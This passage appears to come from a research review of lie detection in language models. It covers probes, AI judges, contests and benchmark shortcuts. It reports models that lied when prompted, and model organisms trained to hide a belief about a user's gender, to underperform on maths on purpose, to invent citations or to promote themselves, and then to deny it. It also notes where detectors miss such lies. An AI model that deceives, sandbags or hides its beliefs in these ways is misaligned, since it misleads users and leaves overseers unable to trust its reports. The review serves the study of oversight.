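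The model may also have been unable to report some of the labelled lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught a model that a star marks the correct answer. When asked how best to record data on fish populations, it chose the starred answer, "a graph", over the correct one, "a chart". It then defended its choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie. But if the process that wrote the explanation had no information about why the model chose the answer, the model was not concealing anything that a follow-up question could reveal. Hopkins and colleagues also consider reflexes and role-play, which worried Smith and colleagues, as possible explanations.

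The best results came from Qwen3-235B, a larger model with no special training, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models generally did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

This is strong evidence that a capable model can recognise many lies of these kinds. However, the score measures agreement with labels that came largely from GPT-5, and two language models may make the same mistakes. Some of the conversations also included an explicit instruction to lie, so a judge that can read the instruction can easily spot the lie.

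### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that researchers had trained into them. It tested four detectors:

- the Apollo probe
- a classifier based on the 50 unrelated questions
- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which uses the activations at the moment when a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it lied
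- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which saw the model's written reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt

The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The result suggests that lies by future models will not necessarily be harder to detect, at least when a prompt tells the model to lie.

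Some of this trend in the judge's scores may reflect how much the models write. The study measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, which do not. GPT-5.5 Pro probably knew most of the trivia answers, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model lied or made a mistake.

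For the second test, the researchers trained 13 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a flaw to study. Some acted on a hidden belief that the user was a woman. These models used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, invented citations or promoted themselves, and denied doing so.

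Cooney and colleagues wanted evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said and had not just learned to output denials. They therefore kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks that called for using the belief but did not ask about it. Models hiding a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the underlying model. For 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. A survey of seven earlier families of model organisms found much weaker evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said.

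The table shows median results for the three detectors that did not use the written reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The low balanced accuracy partly reflects the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag only 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that flags 1% of honest statements and 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it scores lies somewhat higher than honest statements on average. The original Apollo study also had a problem with its threshold. It reported catching at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test at the same 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in its code and got 73.2% after correcting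 it.

Training did not cause all of the drop. When the researchers only prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already scored close to chance, so they apparently don't work on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training weakened it.

The judge did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had the advantage of reading the models' reasoning, and the researchers had selected conversations in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

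Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in testing lie detectors. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, and a detector could do well on all of them but still miss the lies that no existing method can expose.

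Researchers can reduce the problem by verifying beliefs with evidence that the detector doesn't see, as Cooney and colleagues did for the three detectors in the table. Asking the model is not always reliable. When asked about traits such as inventing citations or promoting itself, the standard Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

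Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors may still help as one of several auditing tools, because detecting something that merely correlates with lying can be enough for that purpose.

### When a label marks a type of scenario

Suppose every seller with a bonus in a training set lies and every seller without one is honest. A detector that flags any conversation mentioning a bonus would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on this set, but an AUROC of 0.5 on a test set where every seller has a bonus and half of them lie. Only the second test measures whether the detector can recognise lies, because it can get a perfect score on the first by recognising the scenario.

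Real benchmarks have similar shortcuts. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four models, the models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916, although this rule can't distinguish a false denial from a true one.

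They then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, their main probes, which were based on honest and deceptive role-play, did no better than randomly chosen probes. A probe based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer separated the two groups on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. This suggests that activations can contain useful evidence of what a model knows, but that a standard test may not show whether a probe uses it.

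von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed a different shortcut. They asked three models factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The role alone predicted which answers were false, so the researchers also placed the true and false answers after the same role prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed.

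Further tests showed that some probes had learned shortcuts instead of learning to recognise lies. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. Each earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three, so better training data can remove at least some shortcuts. However, von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts the normal assistant's beliefs, so even a perfect detector of this kind would flag false statements that a model makes while playing a character.

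A detector that learns a shortcut can do worse than chance on other data. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma 3 model had an AUROC of 1.00 on the instructed falsehoods it was trained on but 0.15 on examples from MASK, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. Natarajan and colleagues recommend using different probes for different types of deception. Choosing the best probe for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but they chose the probes after seeing the test results, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

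A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at practical thresholds. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, and none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 47% of lies and flagged 1% of honest statements would have a precision of only 4.5%.

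### A lie-detection contest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest that the research group Cadenza Labs ran with the National Deep Inference Fabric. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) explains that the contest used belief labels.

EleutherAI, a research organisation that competed and led for most of the month, described its main detector in a retrospective. It used a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which answered the user's question itself, listed the claims in the other model's reply, and then assessed whether the reply was deceptive. The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.93 on the public leaderboard, and adding information from inside the model raised this only to 0.945.

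The judge had instructions to call a reply deceptive if any confident claim in it was false, so it would also flag an honest mistake. Its high score suggests that the contest's honest examples contained few such mistakes. EleutherAI itself asks how far the method counts as lie detection.

In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It paired each question with the same reply, which said that the model did not know the answer. Three judges achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 at identifying the false denials. Whether the judge could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. This is reasonable evidence when two models learned from similar text, but it won't help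 with a secret that only one of them knows.

Each probe that EleutherAI tested on a wider collection of datasets did very well on some and worse than chance on others. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winner in the contest's final ranking of detectors with access to model internals used the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript.

EleutherAI also criticises the contest's definition of lying for leaving out the intention to be believed. Liars' Bench uses the same definition, and one of its examples counts as a lie even though the model first says that Ankara is in Turkey and announces that it will give a deceptive answer. The definition also works poorly for long tasks, where a model may mislead people by leaving things out or distorting its report without making a clearly false claim. A detector trained on belief labels would learn to classify such a report as honest.
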